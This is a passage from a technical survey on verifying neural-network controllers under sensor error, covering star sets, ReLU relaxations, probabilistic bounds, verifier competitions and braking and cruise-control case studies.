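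The (F, P, G) model has no separate term for this movement, so P has to include it. But the model also requires P to be decreasing, and c/τ + 2τ rises once τ exceeds 0.22 s. One remedy is to cap the update time τ at 0.22 s or less, so that the total error decreases over the permitted range. The controllers that Gupta and colleagues suggest already have a cap on τ.

Alternatively, the analysis could allow P to rise, but it would then need a different way to find the largest error. For a range of update times, Gupta and colleagues use the error at the shortest one, which is correct for c/τ. But for update times between 0.2 and 1 s, the total error, c/τ + vτ, is 0.9 m at the shortest time and 2.1 m at the longest, so using 0.9 m for the whole range would make the method unsound. Since the total error is a convex function of τ, its maximum is always at one end of the range, and checking both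 ends is enough.

The car can also correct for its own movement. Its controller knows the command, so it can use the equations of motion to predict the current state from the old reading. For the braking car, the predicted distance is the measured distance minus τ times the measured speed. If both measurements may be off by up to 0.5, the prediction can be off by 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 m, instead of 5.5 m without the correction. This works well for a stationary obstacle. VALO's forecasts apply the same idea to moving objects, but the prediction is wrong if a pedestrian changes direction during the sensing time.

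The analysis can also represent the delay directly, by storing the old and current states in the same star set and computing the command from the old one. The two states then share predicate variables, so the error doesn't need to be enlarged. Xu and colleagues introduce a control loop in which the command at step k depends on the state at step k − 1. But when they add estimation errors and compute reachable sets, their formula uses an estimate of the state at step k, which leaves out the delay.

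### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

If no worst-case bound is available, *conformal prediction* can derive a probabilistic one from data. Suppose engineers have measured N errors and will accept a failure probability of δ. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound. With 999 errors and δ = 0.01, this is the 990th smallest. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 1000 positions among the others, so it has at least a 99% chance of staying within the bound. The errors can have any distribution, but they must be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally probable.

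Errors within a run usually aren't exchangeable, since consecutive images have much in common. A simple solution treats each step separately and divides δ among the T steps. For 30 steps and δ = 0.01, each step gets a failure probability of 1/3000. The method then needs at least 2999 recorded runs, and with exactly that many, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step. Such bounds quickly become too loose to be useful. Newer methods treat a whole run as one data point, and some weight the errors at different steps differently.

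Geng and colleagues observe that the error often depends more on the state than on the time. For example, camera images blur at high speed, and LiDAR rays reflect badly at certain angles. Their method divides the states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each, using a genetic algorithm to choose regions that keep the bounds tight. Each region can have its own confidence level, as long as all the bounds hold together over a whole run with probability 1 − δ. An ordinary reachability analysis then treats these bounds as worst cases. When a computed set overlaps several regions, the analysis splits into branches, and the method merges similar branches to keep their number manageable.

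Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. In both cases, the reachable sets were considerably smaller than with time-dependent bounds. They represented the sets with Taylor models (polynomials with an interval for the remaining error), but the same bounds could just as well define boxes for star sets.

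This approach gives up the guarantee for every permitted starting state. It covers a random start from the same distribution as the recorded runs, and the failures may all come from one rare kind of start, such as driving towards a low sun. The recorded errors also come from a particular control loop. A new controller may take the car through other states, so the engineers would have to collect new data. With an anytime sensor, they would also need runs with the update times the controller chooses, since a bound calculated from readings that took 0.2 s may not hold for readings that took 0.05 s.

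### Perception contracts

Hsieh and colleagues work in the opposite direction, first calculating how much perception error the loop can tolerate and then checking how often the real perception program stays within that limit. Their model of perception maps each state to a set of possible readings. They find the centre of each set by fitting a piecewise affine function to the program's outputs, then make the set as large as possible without letting the controller violate the safety requirement. Tools that analyse the controller's code check that the requirement holds, so the proof doesn't depend on the data.

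Later work calls such a model a *perception contract*. Miao and colleagues define a contract as a set that contains every reading the program can return in the permitted conditions, and they require the loop to be safe for all the readings in the set. A box of half-width P(τ) around the true state is a simple candidate, but the size and centre of the set may also vary with the state.

The first condition is the weak point because Hsieh and colleagues could check it only statistically. In simulations of a car that keeps to its lane and a robot that follows rows of corn, the contract matched the real perception program more than 90% of the time under some conditions. In other parts of the state space, sets small enough for the safety proof did not match the program's readings well. The proof covers every reading the contract allows, but it doesn't apply when the program returns a reading outside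 the contract.

Miao and colleagues use contracts to correct perception while the car is driving. Their method uses a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates its own uncertainty, to estimate the set of true states that could have produced a reading. It then gives the controller the riskiest state in that set. For example, if a reading of 30 m could come from any true distance between 27 and 32 m, the car acts as if the distance were 27 m. The correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%) of 45 simulated scenarios where the original cruise control had become unsafe. The corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average, so the car wasn't just braking all the time. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to estimated sets that did not fully satisfy the contract's first condition. The earlier work has the same gap because it also learned the sets from data.

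### Probabilistic star sets

Star sets can also track probabilities. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes a Python tool that uses *probabilistic stars*, or ProbStars. These have the usual centre, basis vectors and constraints, but their predicate variables also follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, truncated to a bounded range. An affine map changes the centre and basis vectors but not the distribution. A cut selects part of the distribution, and the probability of the cut set is the probability that the variables satisfy its constraints.

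Suppose a sensor's distance error has a standard deviation of 0.25 m before truncation at ±0.5 m, and the car hits the obstacle if the reading is more than 0.25 m too high. An ordinary star set shows only that a collision is possible, while a probabilistic star also gives the probability of one, which is about 14%.

StarV can calculate such probabilities exactly for ReLU networks by following every piece into which the network divides the set. This takes a lot of computation, so StarV also has an approximate mode that discards pieces whose probability is below a chosen threshold. For timing requirements, such as reaching a state before a deadline, the approximate mode gives lower and upper bounds on the probability. StarV has analysed learning-based adaptive cruise control and emergency braking systems, as well as linear systems with up to 10,000 dimensions.

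To get these probabilities, the user has to specify the distribution of the errors, which conformal prediction doesn't require. Real perception errors may not be Gaussian. They also tend to persist from one image to the next, so treating them as independent could make the calculated probability of several bad readings in a row too low. The user also still needs a worst-case bound, because truncating the distribution assumes that errors outside the range never happen, and the 14% in the example is incorrect if the sensor can be wrong by 20 m.

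For control loops, StarV's probabilistic analysis is also limited to linear plants. An anytime sensor can violate this restriction even when the plant's differential equations are linear, because if τ varies with the state, the new state is no longer an affine function of the predicate variables. A single probabilistic star then can't represent the new state exactly.

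## Passing a star set through a neural network controller

The analysis has to find every command the network could return for the set of possible sensor readings. It works through the network layer by layer. The affine part of each layer is computed exactly and adds no variables or constraints to the star set, so any approximation error or added variables and constraints come from the ReLUs.

Each ReLU changes only one coordinate, so the analysis can apply them one after another. If a neuron's input is at least zero everywhere in the star set, its ReLU changes nothing. If the input is at most zero everywhere, the ReLU outputs zero, so the analysis sets that entry of the centre and that row of V to zero. Only the remaining neurons, called *unstable*, are difficult to handle, because their input is negative for some readings and positive for others.

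A toy controller with a single hidden neuron shows what happens. Suppose the sensor reports a distance d = 40 + 2α₁ and a speed v = 20 + α₂, with both predicate variables between −1 and 1. The neuron's input is x = 10.5 − 0.5d + 0.5v, which rises when the car is closer or faster. Its output is y = max(0, x), and the network commands an acceleration a = −3 − 2y. Substituting the readings gives x = 0.5 − α₁ + 0.5α₂. This ranges from −1 to 2, so the neuron is unstable. (If the controller also chooses the update time, that is one more output of the last layer, and the analysis treats it like the acceleration.)

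### Splitting the star set

The exact method splits the star set in two at x = 0. The first piece has x ≥ 0, which adds the constraint α₁ − 0.5α₂ ≤ 0.5. In this piece y = x, so a = −4 + 2α₁ − α₂. In the second piece the inequality is reversed, so y = 0 and a = −3. Together, the two star sets contain exactly the commands the controller can give, from −7 to −3 m/s².

The next unstable neuron can split both pieces again, so N unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ star sets. Each has no more predicate variables than the original set but can have up to N more constraints. In their 2019 paper on star sets for neural networks, Tran and colleagues prove that checking safety therefore requires solving 2ᴺ linear programs in the worst case.

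Networks with few inputs stay far below this limit. The braking controller has two inputs, so each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane of readings. The 50 first-layer lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions. Within each region the first layer is affine, so the 30 second-layer neurons add at most 30 more lines, which cut the region into at most 466 parts. That gives at most about 595,000 pieces, compared with 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, on-off patterns. This smaller limit depends on the number of inputs to the network and not on the number of predicate variables in the star set.

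The actual number of star sets varies a lot. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 for one query about an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden neurons. Their StarV tool, whose exact mode splits probabilistic stars at the same places, produced 500 for one such query and 376,352 for another. They report that the first StarV query took about 8 s and the second about 21 minutes on 16 cores.

### Replacing the split with a triangle

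The over-approximate method keeps a single star set. It treats the output y of each unstable neuron as a new predicate variable and ties it to the input x with three constraints. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds of x, these are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold because max(0, x) is never below 0 or x. The third holds because, between x = l and x = u, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the toy neuron, l = −1 and u = 2, so the third constraint is y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. The permitted pairs (x, y) fill the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2).

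The triangle has a base of 1 and a height of 2, so its area is 1. In general the area is −lu/2. All of this area is over-approximation, because the true graph is a bent line with no area. The over-approximation is widest at x = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes every value up to 2/3. The triangle is still the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

To add the triangle to a star set, let cᵢ be the neuron's entry in the centre and Vᵢ its row in the basis matrix, so that x = cᵢ + Vᵢα. In the form that a star set stores, the three constraints are

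- −y ≤ 0
- Vᵢα − y ≤ −cᵢ
- y − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l)

The analysis then sets cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero and gives V a new column for y, with a 1 in row i and zeros elsewhere. Tran and colleagues' pseudocode misprints the right-hand side of the last constraint as ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l). For the toy neuron, this gives −1/3 instead of 1, which would exclude outputs that occur. Masara's algorithm for leaky ReLUs gives the correct value when the negative slope is zero.

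Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three constraints to the star set. If all 80 hidden neurons of the braking controller were unstable, a starting box with two variables and four constraints would grow to 82 variables and 244 constraints.

The triangle is older than its use in star sets. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, describe the same relaxation in Planet, an early tool that combined linear programs with a solver for true-or-false formulas. Other methods use simpler shapes that are easier to compute with. For l = −1 and u = 2, they compare as follows:

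| Shape | Lower limit on y | Upper limit on y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with both lower lines (star sets) | 0 and x | 2(x + 1)/3 | 1 |
| One lower line, y ≥ x | x | 2(x + 1)/3 | 1.5 |
| Parallelogram (zonotopes) | 2x/3 | 2(x + 1)/3 | 2 |
| One lower line, y ≥ 0 | 0 | 2(x + 1)/3 | 3 |

### Finding the bounds l and u

The triangle requires values for l and u, and even the exact method uses them to identify unstable neurons. An interval estimate is a quick way to get these bounds. The analysis stores a range for each predicate variable and adds the variables' extreme contributions to x, ignoring any constraints that prevent those extremes from occurring together. This takes about one multiplication per variable for each bound. Alternatively, solving two linear programs per neuron accounts for all the constraints and gives the exact range of x over the star set.

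Both are sound, but they can differ a lot after the first layer. Suppose the toy network has a second hidden neuron with input x + 1.5. This is always at least 0.5, so the neuron is stable and passes its input on unchanged. A neuron in the next layer receives the difference

z = (x + 1.5) − y = 2 − α₁ + 0.5α₂ − y.

With α₁ and α₂ ranging from −1 to 1 and y from 0 to 2, the interval estimate gives a range of −1.5 to 3.5 for z. The analysis then treats the neuron as unstable and adds a variable and three constraints, which form a triangle of area 2.6. The linear programs also use the constraints that link y to x. Since y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3, z is at least x/3 + 5/6, which is at least 0.5. Since y ≥ x, z is at most 1.5. The neuron is therefore stable and needs no new variable or constraints.

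Computing exact ranges with linear programs takes a lot of time. The last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network needs 100 linear programs, each with up to 255 variables and 760 constraints. A common compromise is to estimate the ranges first. If the estimate shows that a neuron is stable, the exact range would too, so only the other neurons need linear programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how the star-set tool NNV works in stages. It first looks for a failure by simulation, then tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one with a zonotope filter, and splits exactly only if all of these are inconclusive.

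The benefit of the linear programs depends on the network. Tran and colleagues tested StarV on two recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. StarV proved the most cases robust with linear programs. With the estimates and a step that removes older predicate variables, it proved the fewest but needed less memory and scaled better.

### What remains of the link between reading and command

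The output star set uses the same predicate variables as the input star set, so it still records which commands go with which readings. The precision of this record depends on how the analysis treats the unstable neurons.

With splitting, the link between the readings and the command is exact. In each piece, both are affine functions of α₁ and α₂ under the same constraints, so each permitted α gives one reading and the command for that reading. With the triangle, each α still gives one reading, but y can take a range of values, and so can the command. The command is still linked to the readings, though less tightly, because the constraints on y depend on x and therefore on α.

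The toy controller shows the difference. If the readings are exact and the car holds the command for one second, its next speed is v + a.

- In the first piece of the split, v + a = 16 + 2α₁. In the second, v + a = 17 + α₂. Over both pieces, the next speed ranges from 14 to 18 m/s.
- With the triangle, v + a = 17 + α₂ − 2y. The lowest value occurs at α = (−1, −1), where x = 1 and the triangle allows y to reach 4/3. The range is 13.3 to 18 m/s.
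- An analysis that stores speeds and commands separately has speeds from 19 to 21 m/s and accelerations from −7 to −3 m/s², so the next speed ranges from 12 to 18 m/s.

The triangle therefore adds 0.7 m/s to a range of 4 m/s, while ignoring the link adds 2 m/s. In a network with many layers, the triangles add more, because l and u for each later layer come from a set that earlier triangles have already enlarged.

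### Other activation functions

Other piecewise linear functions need only small changes. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor γ instead of setting them to zero. Masara handles it by splitting at zero and scaling the negative piece by γ. HardTanh is constant below −1 and above 1 and equals its input in between, so it can require three pieces.

Tanh and the sigmoid are smooth curves, so splitting into finitely many pieces never makes the result exact. The analysis has to enclose the curve between straight lines. Both functions curve upwards (are convex) for negative inputs and downwards (are concave) for positive ones. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rules for a sine curve with the same pattern:

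- If l ≥ 0, the lower line is the secant, which joins the two ends of the curve, and the upper line is a tangent.
- If u ≤ 0, the secant is the upper line and a tangent is the lower one.
- If l < 0 < u, both lines are tangents, placed so that they also clear the far end of the curve.

For tanh with inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the secant runs from 0.462 to 0.905 and the tangent at x = 1 has a slope of 0.42. The two lines are never more than 0.09 apart over this range. A star set adds the output as one new variable, as it does for a ReLU, and can include several tangents to tighten the enclosure. StarV supports both functions. When the input range is wide, the lines are far from the curve, and the only remedy is to divide the set into narrower parts and enclose the curve separately in each.

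### The ACAS Xu measurements of 2019

Tran and colleagues ran their original star set experiments on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They compared star sets mainly with Reluplex, an exact solver that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs. They also included zonotopes and DeepPoly's method, which bounds each ReLU with one lower and one upper line. The comparison covered 17 queries, all of which turned out to be safe.

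| Method | Queries proved safe | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 17 | 42 to 5,986 s |
| Exact star sets, 90 cores | 17 | 6 to 1,481 s |
| Relaxed star sets, 1 core | 14 | 5.5 to 14 s |
| DeepPoly method, 1 core | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 s |
| Zonotopes, 1 core | 5 | 0.05 to 0.1 s |

Exact star-set analysis was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex, but it ran on 90 cores, and Reluplex can use only one. Tran and colleagues timed one query with different numbers of cores. Star sets took 790 s on one core, slower than Reluplex at 653 s, but 80 s on ten cores and 31 s on 90. The advantage came from how easily the work divides, since each piece of a split set can go to a different core.

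The relaxed star sets gave the more impressive result. On one core, they were on average 118 times faster than Reluplex and failed on only three queries. Zonotopes were even faster because their bounds need no linear programs, but they left 12 queries unresolved. The DeepPoly times are less informative because Tran and colleagues rewrote the method in their own tool, where it also solved optimisation problems to find its bounds.

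Exact splitting did much worse on networks that classify images of handwritten digits. These have 784 inputs, so the geometric limit that helps with small controllers doesn't help here. On a network with 140 neurons, exact splitting proved that the classification couldn't change if every pixel changed by up to 0.0058, compared with 0.0048 for relaxed star sets and 0.0046 for zonotopes. For larger changes it ran out of memory, and on networks with 250 to 4,000 neurons it reached the one-hour time limit. The tighter triangles of relaxed star sets only helped in networks with several layers. On the two networks with a single hidden layer, relaxed star sets gave the same result as zonotopes.

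### Star sets against bound propagation in 2025 and 2026

The strongest general verifiers now rely on *bound propagation*. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial. It takes one quantity, such as the next speed v + a, and looks for a linear function of the network's inputs that never exceeds that quantity. It does this without constructing the output set.

For the toy controller, v + a = 17 + α₂ − 2y. Since y appears with a minus sign, a lower bound needs the upper line for y. Replacing y with 2(x + 1)/3 and then writing x in terms of α gives

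v + a ≥ 15 + (4/3)α₁ + (1/3)α₂.

The smallest value on the right is 13.3, at α = (−1, −1). This matches the bound from the relaxed star set, and finding it here took two substitutions and no linear program. In a deeper network, the substitution continues backwards layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The verifier gives each ReLU only one lower line, y ≥ λx, where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. It adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, but it can't use y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x together as a star set does. It compensates with *branch and bound*, splitting the input box in two when the bound is too weak and trying again on each half. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. As the boxes shrink, more neurons become stable and the lines fit better, so repeating this looser relaxation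 on many small boxes can prove more than computing a tighter one once.

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares such tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one, and every benchmark counts equally toward the total. Kaulen and colleagues report the 2025 results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 results.

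| Tool | Main method | Place in 2025 (7 tools) | Place in 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | 1 | 1 |
| vibecheck | mixture that includes star sets | did not enter | 2 |
| NNV | star sets | 5 | 5 |
| n2v | star sets, zonotopes and boxes | did not enter | 8 |
| nnenum | star sets at several levels of precision | 6 | 11 |

In 2025, NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme. The newcomer vibecheck combines star sets with bound propagation, zonotopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor. Its developers had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months. In 2026, nnenum also finished behind SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for a failure and then tries bound propagation without splitting.

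Tools built mainly on star sets have fallen behind as general-purpose verifiers. The ranking is weaker evidence about controllers, because ACAS Xu is just one of 24 benchmarks in the main track, and another is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The competition also rewards breadth, and nnenum entered only 12 of the 30 benchmarks in the two tracks, while SuperSimple entered all of them. Hardware also affects the results, since nnenum and the star-set part of NNV run only on CPUs. Star sets have been competitive on small fully connected networks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* counts nnenum among the strong tools in that category of the 2022 competition, and finds that the leading verifiers tend to solve different instances, so none dominates the rest.

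Star sets can also outperform other methods on a large network if only a small part of the input varies. Tran and colleagues tested StarV on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with tiny changes allowed in a limited number of pixels. StarV stores its star sets as sparse matrices, which record only the non-zero entries. With 200 pixels varying, StarV finished in 643 s and nnenum in 744 s, while α,β-CROWN reached the 12-hour limit. With 3,000 pixels, only StarV finished, after a little over two hours. StarV's developers ran this comparison under conditions they chose, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

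Another difference is that a verifier in the competition answers a yes-or-no question about the network's output, whereas a control loop needs a set of commands, still linked to the states, to pass on to the plant. Li and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input domains. The plant's star sets are usually skewed, and enclosing one in a box of states would discard the relation between distance and speed. It is better to place the box around the predicate variables and treat c + Vα as an extra first layer of the network, which preserves the relation but ignores any constraint that involves several predicate variables.

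Bound propagation can then supply a star set by computing two linear functions of α, one that is never above the command and one that is never below it. The analysis adds the command to the original star set as a new variable constrained to lie between these functions. For the braking controller, this adds one variable and two constraints, compared with up to 80 variables and 240 constraints when every hidden neuron gets its own triangle. The result is usually less precise because the two functions have to enclose the whole network instead of one neuron.

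## One step of the closed loop with a fixed sensor error

If the update time never changes, an anytime sensor behaves like an ordinary sensor whose error bound is a fixed number ε. The plant also runs for the same time at every step, so the next state of a linear plant is x′ = Mx + Nu, with fixed matrices M and N. Propagating a star set of states through this loop requires only affine maps, Minkowski sums and the ReLU methods.

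### Composing the step

Suppose the current states form a star set x = c + Vα with n coordinates. One step takes four operations.

1. Copy the state, so that each point of the set is a pair (x, x). Both halves have the same centre, basis vectors and predicate variables, so this adds no variables or constraints.
2. Add the sensor error to the second half. The reading becomes x̂ = c + Vα + e, where each of the n entries of e is a new predicate variable between −ε and ε. This adds n variables and 2n constraints. The first half stays as it is, because the error changes what the controller receives but not where the car is.
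3. Pass the reading through the network. With triangles, each unstable neuron adds one variable and three constraints. The command is then u = cᵤ + Vᵤβ, where β contains α, e and the outputs of the unstable neurons.
4. Apply the plant map to the state and the command together. If V₀ is V with an extra zero column for each new variable, then x′ = (Mc + Ncᵤ) + (MV₀ + NVᵤ)β. This adds nothing.

A step with r unstable neurons therefore adds n + r variables and 2n + 3r constraints. Jiang (2023) proves in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* that the network adds r of these variables and 3r of these constraints. If the sensor measures only q quantities instead of the whole state, the error needs q variables instead of n.

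For the braking car, n is 2 and the controller has 80 hidden neurons. If all of them were unstable at every step, each step would add 82 variables and 244 constraints. A box of starting states would grow to 2,462 variables and 7,324 constraints after 30 steps. Usually far fewer neurons are unstable, but every step still adds variables and constraints. Exact splitting adds only the two error variables per step, but it can turn one star set into as many as 2ʳ in one step and 2ʳᵏ in k steps.

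Every step needs its own error variables. Reusing the previous step's variables would force the sensor error to be the same in both steps, so the analysis could miss states that the loop reaches when the errors differ.

### A worked example

Take a plant with one coordinate, x′ = x + u, and a controller with one neuron, u = −0.5·max(0, x̂). The state starts between 1 and 2, and ε is 0.1. The reading x̂ = x + e lies between 0.9 and 2.1, so the neuron is stable and u = −0.5x − 0.5e. The plant map then gives

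x′ = x − 0.5x − 0.5e = 0.5x − 0.5e,

which ranges from 0.45 to 1.05.

An analysis that stores states and commands separately gives x a range of 1 to 2 and u a range of −1.05 to −0.45. Their sum then ranges from −0.05 to 1.55, which is more than two and a half times as wide. The lowest sum combines x = 1 with u = −1.05, but the controller gives that command only when x = 2.

The gap widens quickly over further steps:

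| Step | Shared variables | States and commands stored separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 1.05 | −0.05 to 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.175 to 0.575 | −0.875 to 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.038 to 0.338 | −1.7 to 1.55 |
| 4 | −0.05 to 0.219 | −2.525 to 1.55 |

In the right-hand column, the lower end falls by 0.825 at every step after the first, because the analysis keeps applying the strongest command to the lowest state. No run of this loop goes below −0.1. At x = −0.1 the largest possible reading is zero, so the controller does nothing. If the unsafe set were x ≤ −0.5, the separate analysis would fail at the second step.

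The first three rows of the middle column are exact. At the fourth step, the reading can be as low as −0.0625, so the neuron becomes unstable and the triangle introduces a small error. The exact range is −0.031 to 0.219. By then the star set has six variables (one for the starting state, four for the sensor errors and one for the neuron) and 13 constraints.

In this example, the analysis could also replace the star set with its range after every step. This would lose no information, because the range of a single coordinate describes the set completely and the next sensor error is independent of the past. Each step would then start with one variable and two constraints. With two or more coordinates, replacing the set with a box of ranges, usually called the *interval hull*, discards the relations between the coordinates.

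### An exact algorithm that stores corners

Gupta and colleagues' 2024 paper on anytime perception gives an algorithm for this kind of loop when the controller is linear, u = Kx̂. It performs the same operations as the star-set step, in a slightly different order. Each pass starts with a polytope of pairs (x, u) and multiplies it by the block matrix [M N] to get the new states. It then stacks each state on a copy of itself, adds the error box to the copy, and multiplies the copy by K. Each operation maps polytopes to polytopes exactly, so Gupta and colleagues can prove that the algorithm computes the exact reachable set.

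Their Python implementation stores each polytope as a list of corners. They ran it on a two-dimensional toy system and a four-dimensional model of a two-wheeled balancing robot, each with one control input. The table shows their results for ε = 0.2 next to the largest number of corners the true sets can have.

| System | Step | Reported corners | Largest possible number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
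| Two-dimensional | 1 | 4 | 4 | under 0.01 s |
| Two-dimensional | 3 | 64 | 8 | 0.07 s |
| Two-dimensional | 5 | 1,024 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Two-dimensional | 8 | 65,536 | 18 | 23 s |
| Balancing robot | 2 | 16 | 8 | 0.8 s |
| Balancing robot | 3 | 256 | 16 | 1.2 s |
| Balancing robot | 4 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.6 s |

The limits in the fourth column follow from how the error enters the new state, (M + NK)x + NKe. With one control input, Ke is a single number and N is a single column, so NK maps the error box to a line segment in the direction of N. Adding a segment to a polygon creates at most two new corners, so a polygon that starts with four has at most 18 at step 8. In four dimensions, adding a segment at most doubles the number of corners.

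The reported lists must therefore consist almost entirely of redundant points, which lie inside the polytope or on its boundary between the real corners. In the plane, the reported number is exactly 4ᵏ at step k. The implementation apparently adds each of the error box's four corners to every point on the list and never removes any of the resulting points. For the set of pairs (x, x̂), all of these points are real corners, but they become redundant when K flattens the error box.

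The areas reported for the two-dimensional system look correct, and they suggest that the polygon has even fewer corners. At step 3, the formula 18 + 1216ε + 512ε² gives both reported areas, 281.68 for ε = 0.2 and 4,498 for ε = 2. Similar formulas with whole-number coefficients fit steps 5 and 8. The ε² coefficients at the three steps (512, 2,048 and 6,144) are the ones expected if (M + NK)² is the identity matrix or its negative. In that case, the segments point in only two directions, and the polygon never has more than eight corners.

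The table for the robot also lists sets with four corners and a volume of 112, but a set with only four corners in four-dimensional space is flat and has zero volume. At least one of the two columns must measure something else.

These results are weak evidence for star sets, because a list of corners with redundant points removed would work at least as well for this two-dimensional system. A program that removed those points after every step would store at most 18 corners, and finding the corners of a planar point set is quick. At step 8, a star set would have 16 variables and 32 constraints, which is much smaller than the list of 65,536 corners that includes redundant points.

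Star sets are more useful in higher dimensions, where the true number of corners also grows fast and redundant points are harder to find. The sum of 50 segments in four dimensions can have 39,300 corners, while a star set stores it with 50 variables and 100 constraints. Star sets also help when a neural network replaces K, because each unstable neuron requires a cut or a triangle, and star sets handle both easily.

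The experiments also show how much the loop itself affects the size of the reachable set. Without sensor error, the set's area stays at 18 for all 50 steps. Each step multiplies the area by the absolute value of the determinant of M + NK, so that value must be 1, and the loop does not contract. Gupta and colleagues say they chose K for stability by making the eigenvalues of a closed-loop matrix less than 0. This is the usual condition for differential equations, but a loop that advances in steps contracts only if the eigenvalues are less than 1 in absolute value.

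In a loop that doesn't contract, the effects of old sensor errors never fade. With ε = 0.2, the area grows from 18 to 1,201 by the eighth step, and with ε = 2 it grows to 33,970. Because the algorithm is exact, this growth comes from the loop spreading the states apart, not from over-approximation, and a more precise set representation couldn't prevent it. In the one-dimensional example, old errors do fade because the controller halves their effect at every step.

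### Emergency braking, 2019

The best-known applications of star sets to loops with neural network controllers and linear plants date from 2019 and 2020, and newer papers also use other representations. For example, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a shared representation based on Taylor models for the controller and the plant. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some variables can take only two values.

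In their 2019 braking study, Tran and colleagues analysed both of the car's networks. The second network takes the speed and the first network's braking force as inputs, so its input set has to preserve the relation between the two.

They compared an exact scheme, which follows every star set that the networks produce, with an approximate one. The approximate scheme also splits exactly inside the networks but replaces all the resulting star sets with one interval hull at the end of each step. Five steps took 12 s with the exact scheme and 10 s with the approximate one. For 50 steps, the gap widened to 831 s versus 104 s because the number of star sets kept growing in the exact scheme.

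The interval hull caused almost no error in the first 45 steps and very little in the last five, even though it discards the relation between distance and speed at every step. One likely reason is that the fastest cars also get closest to the obstacle. The most dangerous corner of the box, with the smallest distance and the highest speed, is then close to a state that a car can reach. The error could be much larger for a plant without this pattern.

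Tran and colleagues then looked for the highest starting speed at which they could prove the car safe for 50 steps, raising the speed in small increments until the result became "uncertain". The limit was 4 m/s for starting distances of 10 to 20 m, 10 m/s for 40 to 50 m, and 26 m/s for 90 to 100 m. They estimate that a car braking fully from speed v stops within v²/25 metres, which would allow a starting speed of almost 16 m/s at a distance of 10 m.

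Much of this gap probably comes from the controller rather than the analysis. Training penalised the controller for stopping more than 5 m short of the obstacle, so it learned to brake gently. In the simulated run from 97.3 m, it took about 8.5 s to stop, while full braking would have taken about 2 s.

Fifty steps cover only 3.3 s, and a car that starts far away is still moving at that point. "Safe" means only that full braking could still prevent a collision, so a proof over 50 steps guarantees that a collision is still avoidable after 3.3 s, but not that the network will stop the car.

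### Adaptive cruise control, 2019 and 2020

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses the tool of the same name to analyse a cruise control network with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, which issues a command every 0.1 s. The car it controls drives at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 m behind another car, which suddenly brakes at 5 m/s². The gap must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the controlled car's speed, or about 52 m at the start. The analysis covers 50 steps, or 5 s.

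With a linear plant and interval hulls, NNV proved the loop safe when the lead car's starting speed was 27 m/s or more. Each proof covered a range of 1 m/s and took just under 10 s. The loop was unsafe for starting speeds between 24 and 27 m/s, which NNV took 18 to 19 s to establish. Since an overlap alone is inconclusive, NNV also simulated 1,000 random starts and found real violations.

Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term to the plant, which made it nonlinear. The loop was unsafe for all six ranges of lead speed, and the analysis took about 23 times as long. They call the safety result surprising and attribute it to the controller having been trained on the linear model. But at 30 m/s, the friction changes a car's acceleration by only about 0.05 m/s², which shifts its position by about half a metre in 5 s. Either the proofs for the linear plant had very little margin, or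 the two models differed in some other way.

The same difficulty arose in the cruise control example of the 2019 braking paper, where the lead car braked at only 2 m/s² and started farther ahead. Tran and colleagues proved a controller with five layers of 20 neurons safe for all ten ranges of the lead car's starting position. They proved a controller with ten such layers safe for five ranges, but the result for the other five was "uncertain", and the analysis took up to 64 minutes per range. There were no violations in random simulations of the uncertain cases, so the larger network may have been just as safe but harder to analyse.

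### An underwater vehicle, 2020

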